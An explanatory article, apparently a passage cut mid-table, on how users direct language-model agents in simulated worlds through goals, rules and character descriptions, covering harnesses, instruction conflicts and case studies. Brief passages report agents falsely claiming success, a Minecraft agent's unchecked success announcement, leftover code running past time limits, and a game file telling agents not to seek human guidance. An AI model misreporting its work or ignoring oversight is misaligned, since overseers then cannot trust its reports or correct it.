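# Directing AI agents in plain language: control, reliability and predictability in simulated environments

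## What directing an agent in plain language involves

People now direct software agents by writing to them in ordinary sentences. For example, a player tells a game character how to spend its days, or the owner of an account in a simulated market tells an agent how much risk to take. The agent then acts for hours or weeks, mostly without further input from that person. An *agent* here is a language model that runs in a loop, reading the state of an environment, choosing an action and observing the result. An *instruction* is any text a person gives the agent to shape what it does, from a four-word order to a page describing a character.

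Chatbots and agents both take instructions in plain language, but a chatbot's user reads each answer before it has any effect, while nobody reads most of an agent's output. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents from models by their autonomy. A model returns output only in response to specific input, while an agent senses changes in its environment and acts on them. One sentence from the user therefore has to guide a long series of choices, many of them in conditions the user did not foresee.

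### The agent loop

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. It cannot buy bread or open a door, and it retains nothing between one call and the next. Ordinary software has to make up for both, and it does so by going round the same few steps:

1. The software writes the current state of the environment into a prompt, together with the user's instruction, the actions available and some record of what happened before.
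2. The model reads the prompt and returns text that names an action.
3. The software checks that text and, if the action is a permitted one, carries it out.
4. The result goes into the next prompt, and the round begins again.

The model never touches the environment directly. What reaches the world is whatever the software makes of the model's text.

Working systems add supporting steps. The loop in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) begins by assembling a system prompt, the standing text placed before everything else, from separate blocks covering the agent's identity, memory from earlier sessions, guidance on each tool, facts about the environment, rules of behaviour and specialised skills. Each round then builds the context, calls the model, routes the output either to a tool or to final delivery, collects any tool result and checks whether the accumulated text has grown long enough that the software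 must compact it. The loop stops when the model delivers an answer instead of another action. An agent in a simulated town has no answer to deliver, so something else has to end the run, such as the town's clock, a spending cap or the user.

The software around the model is the *harness*. It builds the prompt, keeps the memory, checks the output and carries out the actions. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026) describes an agentic large language model (LLM) as an LLM plus a harness. The term came to AI from software testing and is still used loosely, so *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) proposes four conditions that a system must meet while the task is running. The system must have a loop of reasoning, action and observation, and an interface through which the model observes and changes an environment. It must also actively manage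 what enters and leaves the model's context, and have at least one control, such as a limit or a check, that works even if the model doesn't follow its instructions.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) divides the labour a little differently. The harness limits what actions can reach but does not re-evaluate the model's output. The difference matters in practice to a user whose instruction includes the words "never spend more than 50 coins a day". If the harness only passes the words to the model, the limit holds for as long as the model keeps to it. If the harness instead checks every purchase against the limit and blocks any that would exceed it, the user has a *hard limit*, which holds whatever the model returns.

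A model can read only a limited amount of text in one call, called its *context window*. Apart from what the model learned in training, everything that influences its next action must fit in this window. A harness manages this limit through *memory*. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* distinguishes short-term memory, which is the context window itself, from a working scratchpad and from long-term memory, which is stored in a database outside the model. A database record affects the model only after the harness retrieves it and adds it to a prompt. Keeping the whole history in the context window is a poor substitute because, as de Macedo points out, models do worse when useful information is diluted in a long history.

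The same can happen to the user's instruction. If the harness leaves it in the conversation history and shortens the history when space runs out, "save money for a house" may become "save money" without anyone having decided to change it. A harness can keep the instruction intact by repeating it in every prompt.

### Simulated worlds, shared worlds and the people around them

An environment is *simulated* when software holds its whole state and determines what every action does. A bakery in a simulated town is a few records: the number of loaves in stock, their price and the money in the till. Experimenters can therefore restart the same town, change one number and watch what happens. An agent in the town may still see only part of it. *NAIL* (Hausknecht, Loynd and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that plays text adventures, games in which the player types commands and reads what happens.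 According to the paper, such games commonly have tens to hundreds of locations, and the player gets a description of only the current one.

An environment is *shared* when several agents or people can read and change its state. An environment can be simulated without being shared, such as a table of virtual blocks with a single operator, and the reverse is true of a company's code repository. The environments that matter most for this subject are both simulated and shared.

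The *user* is the person who instructs an agent and on whose behalf it acts. The *developer* built the agent, usually before that user arrived, and made many of the decisions about how it works. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), a harness determines what the model sees, which tools it may call, where it stores state, how observations come back, when checks run, how it recovers from failures and when it may stop. Someone typing into a text box on a public platform may set none of this. When an agent doesn't respond to a rise in prices, it is therefore hard to tell from the outside whether the user's instruction was poor, the model chose badly, or the developer never put prices into the prompt.

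Other people's agents share the same environment. To any one agent, the others are part of the surroundings, where they buy up bread, bid for houses and start conversations. What they say enters the agent's context window as text, alongside its own user's instruction, and the model distinguishes the two only through its training and the labels the harness attaches.

### Saving for a house

Suppose a user tells an agent in a simulated town, "Save money for a house." The agent earns 10 coins a day, a day's food costs 3 and the cheapest house costs 400. The agent saves 7 coins a day and at that rate could buy the house on day 58. At the end of day 20 it has 140 coins, and overnight the price of food doubles.

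On the morning of day 21, the harness writes a prompt. It contains a description of the agent's character, the user's sentence, a few notes from memory, a list of possible actions and the current state: 140 coins, no food, and bread at 6 coins. The model returns a line that amounts to "buy one loaf". The harness checks that buying is on the list and that the agent has enough money. The town's software then subtracts 6 coins from the balance and adds a loaf to the agent's goods, and the next prompt shows 134 coins. The agent eats, goes to work and ends the day with 144 coins.

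The previous day's prompt gave the price of bread as 3 coins and this one gave it as 6, but the sequence included no statement that prices had doubled. The model can compare the two prices only if the old one is still in the context window or in a note that the harness fetched.

Suppose the model can make the comparison. If the agent carries on as before, it now saves 4 coins a day, so it needs another 65 days to save the missing 260 coins and can buy the house on day 85. It could accept this delay, or it could eat every other day, which keeps its savings at 7 coins a day but reduces its health. It could also take a second job, sell its tools, borrow from a neighbour, or spend all 140 coins on bread in the hope of selling it at a higher price next week. Each of these options could count as saving for a house.

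The user's sentence is an *underspecified instruction*, meaning that several courses of action would satisfy it but the user would not accept all of them. Anyone who relies on an agent first needs to know how it interprets such an instruction and where that interpretation comes from.

If the agent starts skipping meals when food becomes expensive, that may be *adaptation*, a change in its actions that serves the instruction under new conditions. It may also be *drift*, a departure from the instruction over time without the user's consent. Because the actions are identical, telling the two apart requires knowing what the user wanted, and the user may not have worked that out before prices rose.

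*Control* is the degree to which a user can bring about, change and stop an agent's behaviour as intended. A user who checks on the agent on day 30 and dislikes what has happened might type "eat properly". The user's control then depends on the effect of this new instruction, which joins the earlier one in the prompt and conflicts with it. The agent may go back to eating regular meals permanently, or for only two days.

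*Predictability* is how accurately someone can forecast an agent's behaviour, such as what it would do if the price of food doubled. It depends on who is forecasting, since a developer who has watched a thousand such agents may do better than a user on day 1. Predictability is separate from control, because a user who watches closely and intervenes often may steer an agent well without ever guessing its next move. *Reliability* is distinct from both, and part of it is whether the agent would respond to the price in the same way each time if it went through the same three weeks ten times.

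The example leaves out why the price of food doubled. The town's software may have randomly generated a bad harvest. Or several hundred other agents, whose users had also told them to prepare for the future, may have bought bread to store. Each of those instructions could be sensible on its own, and the agents would still have together caused the shortage that each now has to cope with.

### From the block world to public platforms

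People have been typing orders to simulated worlds for more than fifty years. SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology around 1970, moved toy blocks on a simulated table in response to typed English. Winograd's dissertation on the program, *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (1971), includes a long sample dialogue. Told to pick up a big red block, SHRDLU first cleared a green one off the top, then typed "OK". Told to grasp "the pyramid" in a scene that had three, it did nothing and typed that it did not understand which one. It stopped in mid-sentence at the word "steeple", but built one after the operator defined a steeple as a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid. In the preface, Winograd imagines computers that take instructions as a librarian or secretary would and ask for more information when the instructions are unclear.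 However, the dialogue made the program look more capable than it was. In *Oral history interview with Terry Allen Winograd* (1991), Winograd recalled working through the dialogue line by line and said that nobody had tried to get SHRDLU to the point where someone else could sit down and use it to move blocks.

Strangers did use text adventures, and could do so because the games kept the language small. Zork, as Lebling, Blank and Anderson describe it in their 1979 paper of the same name, had 191 rooms, 211 objects and a vocabulary of 908 words, of which 71 were distinct actions. Its parser, the part that turned a typed line into something the game could execute, first checked that every word was in the vocabulary, then reduced the line to one action and at most two objects. A player who typed "attack" while carrying two weapons got a question back about which to use. The game's clock did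 not advance after a line the parser could not read, so a typing error did not run down the player's lamp. The commercial *Zork I* recognised 697 words, enough for about 164 trillion possible five-word commands according to *Situated Language Learning via Interactive Narratives* (2021). Yet *Affordance Extraction with an External Knowledge Database for Text-Based Simulated Environments* (2022) points out that one could, in principle, write out every combination a parser accepts and turn the game into multiple choice. The player was in effect choosing from a hidden menu, and learned its limits when the game refused a command. These refusals were regular enough for software to recognise. Hausknecht and colleagues trained a small classifier on 2,042 replies from games, and it put the chance that "I don't know the word xyzzy" signalled a successful action at about 11 percent.

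Language models let people instruct agents without choosing from a menu of commands. The Decoder's *"Aivilization" experiment lets over 22,000 AI agents model what future societies could become* reports that AIvilization, a simulated society at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, had more than 22,000 agents in 2025. Generative Agents, a 2023 project from Stanford and Google, had a few dozen in its virtual town. DX Terminal Pro, a trading platform, followed in 2026. On platforms like AIvilization and DX Terminal Pro, where people instruct their own agents in a shared world, users can enter nearly any sentence. The parser had to stop at an unknown word, but the model has no word list to check against and no rule that forces it to stop. It can return an action even if the sentence is vague, contradictory or contains an invented word. It may return a question instead, if the harness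 provides a way to reach the user and the user is there to answer.

That removed a nuisance, but it also removed a source of information. A player of *Zork* learned at once that a command had failed. Someone who tells a town agent to save for a house sees it buy bread and go to work, but an agent whose harness had lost the instruction might do the same. Confirmations are also less reliable than they used to be. SHRDLU typed "OK" when it carried out a command, whereas an agent's report that the savings are on track is just more text generated by the model. De Macedo describes agents that meet an obstacle and falsely report success. To find out whether the instruction took hold, a user has to check the balance over many days and infer the answer from how it changes.

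## Goals, commands, standing rules and character descriptions

The user gave the agent in the simulated town a goal, "save money for a house". The user could also have typed a command ("buy two loaves now"), a standing rule ("never borrow from a neighbour") or a character description ("you are a cautious baker who hates debt"). All four reach the model as text in a prompt, but they specify different things, apply for different lengths of time and require different evidence to tell whether the agent obeyed.

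| Kind | Example | What it fixes | How long it binds | Evidence that the agent obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command | "Buy two loaves now" | One definite action | Until the agent has carried it out | The action appears in the log |
| Standing goal | "Save money for a house" | A result, with the steps left to the agent | Until the agent reaches the result or the user withdraws the goal | Progress over many steps, compared with what conditions allowed |
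| Standing rule | "Never borrow from a neighbour" | Which actions the agent may take, and when | Until the user withdraws it | No breach on occasions when a breach was possible |
| Character description | "You are a cautious baker who hates debt" | Who the agent is, with its actions left to follow from that | For as long as the description stays in use | A pattern across many actions, which someone has to judge |

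A user can check whether an agent carried out a command with one look at the log. A goal takes longer to check, and the outcome alone can mislead. A diligent agent may miss a goal of 400 coins because the price of bread doubled, while an idle one may reach it through a gift. With a standing rule, it is easier to show that the agent broke it than that the agent followed it. A single loan proves that the agent broke "never borrow", but a month without loans is weak evidence of obedience if nobody offered one.

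Character descriptions are the hardest to check because almost any single action fits almost any character. Researchers therefore tend to grade the portrayal. On the 1-to-5 scale in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (2026), a plausible reply that could have come from many characters gets a 3. *RoleFUZZER* (2026) makes a role checkable by splitting it into separate rules with criteria for a breach. For a game villain, breaches include showing sincere concern for the players and mentioning prompts or scoring. Turning a character description into standing rules makes it easier to test but covers less, since an agent could follow every rule and still play a dull villain.

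In some software, users sort instructions by kind. The moo-agent tutorial *Running Your First Autonomous Agent* explains how to set up an agent for a text-based world, using one file with separate headings for the agent's mission, persona and rules. The user types commands into a different box while the agent plays. Most platforms have fewer separate places for instructions, and people write sentences that don't fit neatly into any of them.

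### Two borderline cases

"Be careful with money" is phrased like a standing rule, as an order with no end date, but it works as a character description because it doesn't specify which purchases would break it. Buying ten loaves the day after the price doubled might be reckless, or it might be prudent if the price is about to double again. "Never spend more than 50 coins a day" is a rule, because anyone can tell when it has been broken.

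The wording of a trait such as "careful" partly determines whether it changes the agent's behaviour. According to *Consistent but Biased* (2026), earlier research found that the story around a task explained several times more of the variation in models' behaviour than the persona did. The persona effects that carried over from one story to another came from descriptions whose words corresponded to actions. The foraging experiment in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) used such descriptions, pairing an attitude towards risk with a stated intention about what to do when a choice carried risk, rather than using a broad label such as "cautious". The town agent's user could do the same with "you dislike gambling with money, and when a purchase costs more than a day's wages you intend to wait a day". This is still a character description because it forbids nothing, but the user can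 check the log to see whether the agent waits.

Models also make the opposite mistake and treat loose guidance as a rule. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes the development of DX Terminal Pro, where 3,505 agents traded their users' real cryptocurrency for 21 days. Users could set how actively their agent traded on a scale from 1 to 5. In tests before the launch, the developers added minimum percentages for how often agents at each level should hold off from trading. They meant these as rough pacing, but the model treated them as targets. Agents at level 5 traded at a rate of 8.3 percent, below those at level 3 (10.7 percent) and level 4 (12.9 percent). The levels worked as intended again once the developers replaced the numbers with comparative wording. Similarly, some agents treated the ceiling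 in "allocate up to 33%" as a target and kept rebalancing towards it. Numbers make an instruction easier to check, but they can also lead agents to apply it more strictly than its author wanted.

"Study until your score passes 500" is a standing goal with an end point. It resembles a command because it names one activity and a definite end, but an agent can't carry it out in one go. The instruction fixes the result and leaves the agent to decide when to eat and sleep, how to get money for food, and whether to pay for lessons or read alone. "Read for two hours" is a command because it fixes the action, and the agent is done when the time is up. If the user adds "and don't work before then" to the first instruction, it also contains a standing rule, which lapses once the score passes 500.

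A user who only wants the agent to study may not care whether the instruction is called a goal or a command, but on a platform that handles the two differently, the choice affects what happens to the instruction.

### Goals and commands in AIvilization

*Aivilization v0* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such platform, AIvilization, where agents work, trade, study and apply for jobs, and need food and sleep to keep going. Game time runs seven times as fast as real time. A user begins with a character description. According to Aivilization's guide page *Character Creation*, this can be one of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types or a fuller profile that the platform generates from a questionnaire and open questions. After that, the user steers the agent mainly through two channels, one for long-term goals and one for commands.

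A long-term goal goes into the agent's long-term memory and also becomes the top-level objective in its planner, the part of the harness that breaks large aims into smaller tasks. The objective affects every level of the plan below it, including how the planner divides the agent's life into parallel branches such as production, trading and personal development, which task comes first when energy or money is short, and which branch gives way when two conflict. The planner redoes its highest-level breakdown only after a major change in circumstances, so a goal stated in one sentence can guide many rounds of action without the user repeating it.

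A command such as "buy 10 fish now" takes a shorter route:

1. A small local planner turns the sentence into a sequence of actions, and the full planner does not run.
2. A simulator projects what those actions would do to the agent's current state. If the agent lacks the money, for example, it tries to repair the plan.
3. The agent carries out the actions.
4. The harness writes the plan, its execution and the outcome into short-term memory, where they influence the next rounds of planning.
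5. Over time, some of these experiences may pass into long-term memory and alter the agent's habits, preferences and even its values.

According to Aivilization's *Temporary Prompt*, another page of the guide, each command uses up a ticket, and the daily supply of tickets depends on the level of the agent's home. The guide also describes a daily plan, which lies between the two channels. According to Aivilization's *Daily Plan*, a user can change the plan once per game day (about three and a half hours of real time), and it stays in force until the user replaces it.

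The last step of the command route can turn a single command into a lasting preference. The user asked for ten fish once, but if the purchase goes well and similar ones follow, the agent may come to prefer fish, and long-term memory then feeds that preference back into its choice of goals. The command has then become part of the character description, although the user never wrote it there. A user who ordered fish because it was cheap that morning could end up with an agent that keeps buying it when it is expensive. The user also can't withdraw the command, since it ended when the agent bought the fish.

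Fan and colleagues present this as an advantage. They say an agent that absorbs its user's style of management needs fewer orders later and doesn't swing between unrelated instructions. However, they describe the mechanism's design but don't report how often a command changes a habit or how many repetitions that takes. A sample profile in their paper lists buying fish from the market when hungry among the agent's habits and a purchase of six fish among its recent actions, but it doesn't show whether a user's command started the habit.

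Ordinary conversation can have the same effect. According to the guide, the agent stores what its user says in everyday chat in long-term memory, where it influences the agent's behaviour and the jobs it looks for. A passing remark that a friend earns well as a chef might therefore act as an instruction. Learned behaviour is easier to reverse in Moo-agent, because the harness writes new rules and notes to a separate file. Deleting that file removes what the agent has learned and leaves its original description intact.

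Goals can also have effects that show up much later. Fan and colleagues found in the platform's logs that agents who reached high-status jobs had often received early instructions to study before working, such as "Do not work yet; study until your education score exceeds a specified threshold." This plausibly helps because studying takes money and time at the start, and an agent that attends only to its immediate needs may take a low-paid job and stay there. The best jobs require good housing and high scores, at least 421 for a hospital director and 604 for a chief executive.

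The paper describes this as only a correlation. The successful agents may have had better starting conditions, and testing whether the instruction helped would require a controlled experiment that gave it to some agents and not others. Users who think to write "study first" may also check on their agents most often, which would produce the same pattern even if the instruction did nothing. The instruction's effect also depends on what other users' agents do. The platform sets the required score for each job at a fixed minimum or at the level that a set share of all agents reach, whichever is higher. For chief executives that share is 6.5 percent. If every user told their agent to study first, the required score would rise and most of the agents would still miss the top job.

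### Inner voices, souls and coaches

In AIvilization, how much of the agent a sentence can affect depends on the channel through which it enters. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) instead varied who appeared to be speaking. It gave each of the 25 inhabitants of a small virtual town a one-paragraph description covering the character's job and relationships. The software split the paragraph at its semicolons and stored each phrase as one of the agent's first memories, in the same list as everything the agent later saw and did.

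To talk to an agent, a user first chooses a role. For example, a user speaking as a news reporter asks John Lin, who runs the pharmacy, about the candidates in the local election. John answers that he and his friends have discussed Sam Moore's candidacy and agreed to vote for him. To give an order, the user speaks as the agent's "inner voice", and the agent treats the order as its own thought. When the user tells John in this way, "You are going to run against Sam in the upcoming election", John decides to stand and tells his wife and son.

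According to Park and colleagues, the inner voice makes an agent more likely to treat a sentence as a directive. This is probably because the agent takes the sentence as its own thought, so there is no other person to refuse. If a reporter told John to run for office, he could politely decline, and much of the fiction and conversation that models learn from contains such replies. The inner voice also hides the source of the instruction. Anything in the agent's memory that refers to the decision will present it as John's, and an observer who reads only the town's conversations would see no sign that a user was involved.

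The town's best-known episode started similarly, when the researchers gave one agent, Isabella, the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party at her café from 5 to 7 p.m. Isabella filled in the steps for this standing goal herself, inviting people over two days and decorating the café the afternoon before. Another agent, Maria, had only a crush on Klaus written into her character description. She invited him to the party without being instructed to, and both were among the five who came. Isabella's actions were easy to predict from her goal, but Maria's crush could have led to many different things or to nothing.

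VEGA, a prototype from Microsoft Research and Xbox, relies almost entirely on character descriptions. According to Microsoft's *Vibe Gaming*, each player writes a "soul" for a character, which then lives in a 3D world of blocks even while the player is away. The soul is free text of any length and structure. It doesn't prescribe particular actions, but it affects what the character notices, which goals it pursues and how it responds to others. Under the heading "Influence, Not Control", *Vibe Gaming* explains that players can talk to the character to suggest a direction or point out a problem. The character may follow the suggestion, ask what the player means, explain its reasoning or resist a request that conflicts with who it is.

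Such a character can decline a request for a reason that its player wrote, which makes it harder to tell obedience from failure. If a timid character won't enter a cave, it may be acting according to its soul, or the model may have mishandled the request. The character's explanation doesn't show which, because the model could produce an equally fitting one in either case. Microsoft demonstrates the design but gives no figures on how often characters resist or whether players agree with their reasons.

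SpaceMolt, a text-only online space game, describes its human users as "observers and coaches". The players are AI agents, which share a market and can each take one action every ten seconds. SpaceMolt's *We Built an Economy in Six Days* (2026) reported 2,304 registered players that February. A user can nudge an agent towards a style of play, such as mining or piracy. According to *SpaceMolt*, an account by the game's creator, Langworth, an agent by default first asks its user how it should play, and the user can interrupt at any time to redirect it.

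However, the agent also reads instructions that the user didn't write. SpaceMolt gives every agent a file of instructions, and Briefly's *No humans allowed* quotes a passage that tells agents not to seek guidance from people once they are playing: "You decide. You act. They watch." A coach can therefore step in, but shouldn't expect the agent to ask for help. Users bring their own agents to SpaceMolt, so this text comes from neither the user nor the agent's developer. If the user had told the agent to check with them before every large purchase, it would have conflicting instructions from different people.

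### When instructions conflict

Instructions can conflict just as easily when they all come from the same user. If a user describes an agent as a cautious baker who hates debt, then types, "Borrow 50 coins and buy flour," the agent can't fully obey the command and stay in character. Its response depends on which instruction takes priority, which the developer may have specified or left to the model.

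In AIvilization the command would probably take precedence. A command interrupts whatever the agent is doing, and according to the guide, daily plans don't affect it. It also skips the full planner, where the agent's personality and values help rank tasks. On the shorter route that commands take, a simulator checks whether an action is possible, but not whether it suits the character. In VEGA the character could prevail, because the design allows it to resist what conflicts with its soul. In moo-agent some rules come before everything else. The software compares each new line from the game with a list of patterns and, if one matches, sends the prepared response without calling the model. The operator's commands go through the model, which reads them together with the mission and persona.

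Barton and colleagues set out a longer order of precedence for DX Terminal Pro. Conditions for a valid trade came first, then strategies the user had marked as high priority, those marked medium, the user's numerical settings, and finally low-priority suggestions. Each written strategy also had an expiry date, so users had to decide how long it would apply. Maximum trade size and a few other restrictions were hard limits.

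Stating an order of precedence in the prompt was not enough to make the model follow it. One version let high-priority strategies override the general advice on pacing, but gave this exception after the advice. The pacing advice still accounted for 68.6 percent of the cases in which agents held off from trading. The developers fixed this by putting the exception first, so that the model read it before the advice that would have stopped the trade.

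Model developers more often rank instructions by who sent them. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models' behaviour, which has five levels of authority: root, system, developer, user and guideline. An agent trained on such a ranking should follow its developer over its user, and its user over text it finds in the environment. This helps when another player tells the baker to hand over its savings, but it doesn't settle the conflict over the loan, because the character description and the command both come from the user and have the same rank.

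One remedy is to attach a priority number to each instruction and tell the model to follow the one with the lower number when two conflict. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 853 tasks with up to 12 levels of priority. To pass a task, a model had to follow every instruction that should have taken precedence, and in the coding tasks its program also had to work. The best models of early 2026 passed fewer than half of the tasks, and they did worse as the number of levels grew. Changing only the format of the priority labels lowered some leading models' scores by more than 8 percentage points. A user who gives three or four instructions sets an easier problem, but an agent may have collected dozens after weeks of play.

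When instructions have no clear order of priority, the layout of the prompt can determine which one a model follows. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 openly available models pairs of incompatible instructions and changed only how the instructions arrived. When both were in one message, the models followed the first between 72 and 95 percent of the time, depending on the model. When each had its own message, they followed the first only 23 to 63 percent of the time, and in most of the set-ups tested they followed the later message more often. The conflicts concerned things like file locations and output formats, so the figures may not carry over to characters and loans. If they do, the baker would tend to refuse the loan when the harness pastes the command below the character description in a single block, and would borrow more often when the command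 arrives separately. The user would have typed the same words in both cases and could not see which layout the harness had used.

The agent would also be unlikely to mention a conflict between its instructions. In experiments by Laddha and colleagues, at most 2.92 percent of the replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions pointed out the conflict or hedged. Barton and colleagues suggest catching contradictions before the agent starts. If a user's written strategy is to hold a token permanently but they choose the setting for short holding periods, ordinary software can compare the two and ask which they meant.

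## How a sentence becomes an action

The same two sentences can lead to different actions depending on how the harness lays them out. An instruction goes through seven steps and can fail at any of them. The harness stores the instruction and places it in a prompt, the model interprets it and returns an action, and the harness checks the action, carries it out and records the outcome.

### From the text box to the log

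Suppose the user in the simulated town types, "Always keep two loaves in the house." The harness has to store this sentence somewhere that outlasts the conversation. ARDena, a talking on-screen character from the University of Osijek, keeps its instructions in a repository outside the program. The software recognises the user through a webcam and fetches that person's *scenario*, a set of instructions for one activity (Borozan and Matijević, 2026).

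ARDena rebuilds its prompt at every turn from a static layer (the character's identity, manner and knowledge of the user), the scenario, and the state of the conversation. A change to the scenario therefore takes effect at the next turn, without a restart. In the town, each prompt would similarly include the rule about loaves and the current stock of bread.

The model then has to work out what the sentence requires today. If one loaf is left, the agent needs to buy one more, or two if it is about to eat. The model also has to return its decision in a format the harness can parse. "I'll pop to the bakery" may be the right decision, but the harness can't carry it out if it needs an action, an item and a quantity.

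Software then checks the reply. It can easily test whether the reply has the right form, whether the item is for sale and whether the agent has enough money. It usually can't test whether the purchase is what the user meant, so an agent told to buy bread could choose a hat and still pass all three tests. Even a valid purchase can fail if another agent takes the last loaf first.

If the house has no bread that evening, the harness may have left the sentence out of the prompt, the model may have misread it, the checks may have rejected a good order, or the bakery may have sold out. A log of each round's prompt, reply, check and result shows which of these happened.

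Every step before the checks depends on the model following written instructions. Borozan and Matijević tried ARDena with four scenarios, including a maths lesson and a storytelling game, and saw no departures from the instructions. They describe the results without giving counts, and they acknowledge that prompting cannot guarantee compliance.

### Tool calls, programs and keystrokes

An agent that has decided to buy two loaves can act on the decision by choosing a ready-made action from a list, writing a program, or operating the keyboard and mouse as a person would.

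Choosing from a list requires the least from the model. The developer has already written a "buy" function, or *tool*, that handles walking to the bakery and paying, so the model only supplies "bread" and "2". On the trading platform DX Terminal Pro, the model had to end every round with exactly one of three calls, to buy, to sell or to record an observation without trading. A short list makes output easy to check but limits what an instruction can achieve. If the list has no action for bargaining, "haggle over the bread" will at best lead to an ordinary purchase.

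A program can combine basic actions in ways the developer didn't prepare. For example, it could compare prices at three shops, buy at the cheapest and stop when the agent has 20 coins left. Voyager, a 2023 system from Nvidia and several universities, worked this way in Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and making tools in a world of blocks. ZDNET's *How Nvidia uses GPT-4 to make AI better at Minecraft* describes how the model GPT-4 wrote code for a task, the game ran it, and the result went back to the model for another attempt. When a program tried to make an acacia axe, which doesn't exist in the game, it produced an error and the model used that information to revise its code, much as a player of *Zork* could learn from a refused command.

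Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026), in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, tried the same approach on a much longer task. They gave four agents a one-paragraph description of the game that told them to defeat the Ender Dragon, its final opponent, by any means within the rules. Each agent wrote programs with Mineflayer, a library of basic actions such as walking, digging and attacking. After running a program, the agent read text output that gave its position, health and inventory, what it had found, or an error. The team won after 27 hours and 14 minutes, 2,783 programs and 605 deaths. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours*, a single agent that ran mostly on Claude Opus 5 had earlier killed the dragon with 37 ready-made, high-level tools. The Gemini agents made their own tools, including 42 helper functions that they could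 reuse in later programs.

Programs create problems that single actions don't. A program keeps running while the world changes, and in Minecraft a teammate's chat message reached an agent only with the output of its next program. Half the programs ran for more than 33.5 seconds, so a warning to stop because of lava could arrive too late. Some code kept running after its program's time limit, and the agents wrote a counter to make this leftover code stop itself.

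The model can also write a report of success into a program before the program runs. Part of one agent's program announced a success in the chat without checking the result. The announcement was false, and the agent retracted it two minutes later. Faldor and colleagues kept every program, its output, the chat and the server's log, so they could compare what agents reported with what had happened.

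The win shows that a one-paragraph goal can guide more than a day of self-written code, but it doesn't show how often it would do so. Exame's *IA do Google morre 605 vezes antes de zerar Minecraft* (2026) notes that this was a single run on the Easy setting, and that Mineflayer supplies information a human player can't see.

Keyboard and mouse input needs no such library and can in principle work in any game a person can play. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024) describes SIMA, an agent trained in more than ten 3D environments that used this kind of input. SIMA received an instruction and the image on the screen, and returned keystrokes and mouse movements. It had no access to a game's internal data, and the games didn't pause while it computed. It could carry out short tasks, such as going to a campfire.

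Its successor, SIMA 2, is built on one of Google's Gemini models. The model receives the instruction and recent video frames and returns text in a fixed format (SIMA Team, 2025). Ordinary software converts this text into presses of any of 96 keys, mouse clicks and small mouse movements. The model can also generate reasoning and conversation. When a user told it to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato, it generated reasoning that identified this as the red house, and went there. The first SIMA had learned language only from descriptions of gameplay and couldn't generate text.

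SIMA 2 roughly doubled its predecessor's success rate in the games used for training. This improvement required game training as well as a model that understood the sentences. Despite considerable work on their prompts, Gemini models without the game training succeeded on only 3.2 percent of tasks for the small Flash-Lite version, on which SIMA 2 is based, and 7.0 percent for the larger Pro version. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

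Julian Togelius, a professor at New York University, called real-time play from visual input alone "hard mode" in NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*. An agent must also be trained to stop, whereas a "buy" function ends on its own. The SIMA Team included training examples in which the agent does nothing, so that it would stay still after finishing a task.

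The SIMA Team also tried putting a second model, Gemini Pro, between the user and SIMA 2. Gemini Pro took recent video as input and, every so often, wrote new instructions for SIMA 2. This helped with long tasks such as building a campfire from a diagram, but SIMA 2 was then following Gemini Pro's version of the user's request.

The route also affects how easily a developer can turn an instruction into a hard limit. If the agent acts through tool calls, the harness can enforce "never spend more than 50 coins a day" just by reading the price and quantity in each call and keeping a running total. If the agent writes programs, the check has to go in the purchase function that every program uses. If it uses a keyboard and mouse, the harness can't distinguish a click on "buy" from any other click, so the limit would probably have to be part of the game.

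### Inside DX Terminal Pro

The company DXRG launched DX Terminal Pro on 24 February 2026, after running a play-money version with 36,651 agents (DXRG, 2026). Each user put the cryptocurrency ETH into a *vault*, an account controlled by a program on a blockchain, and an agent traded it for any of 12 new tokens. Users could change their instructions, pause the agent and withdraw ETH that it hadn't invested, but they couldn't choose individual trades. Every purchase or sale cost 2.3 percent in fees.

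All 3,505 agents used the same model, Qwen3-235B, which the harness called 12 to 15 times an hour for each agent. Barton and colleagues count 7.5 million calls and roughly 300,000 blockchain actions over the 21 days, so about 24 of every 25 calls led to no transaction.

A user could write a strategy for FEET, one of the tokens, such as "If FEET falls 20 percent in a day, sell half of it," and mark it as high priority. The platform stored the sentence on the blockchain with its priority and expiry date. The harness read the latest version before every call, so a correction could take effect within about five minutes.

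The harness then filled in the same template for every agent. The template held the general rules, market data, the user's strategies and slider settings, the agent's holdings and recent decisions, the trading limits and the time. Moving a slider could also add sentences to the prompt that the user did not see. At risk level 4 or 5, for example, the prompt included a statement that newly launched tokens were valid candidates.

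The prompt required the model to sort each high-priority instruction into one of four types: an immediate action, a triggered action, a restriction or a hold rule. The sentence about FEET is a triggered action, so the agent should wait until the price has fallen far enough. If the model misclassified it as an immediate action, it would sell half the holding at once. The model repeated this sorting at each of thousands of calls and could misclassify the same sentence at any of them.

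Once the price had fallen far enough, the model would return a call to sell, with the token, the amount and a short reason. Software checked that the token existed, that the vault held enough of it and that the trade stayed within the limits. The harness could submit swaps from the vault but could not withdraw money or change the owner's settings. The log linked the prompt, the reply and its reasoning, the checks and the final transaction.

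Users' settings differed in force, depending on where they took effect:

| What the user set | Where it took effect | If the model ignored it |
|---|---|---|
| Five sliders for trading activity, risk, trade size, holding style and diversification | In the prompt only | The trade could still go through |
| Written strategies, with priority and expiry date | In the prompt only | The trade could still go through |
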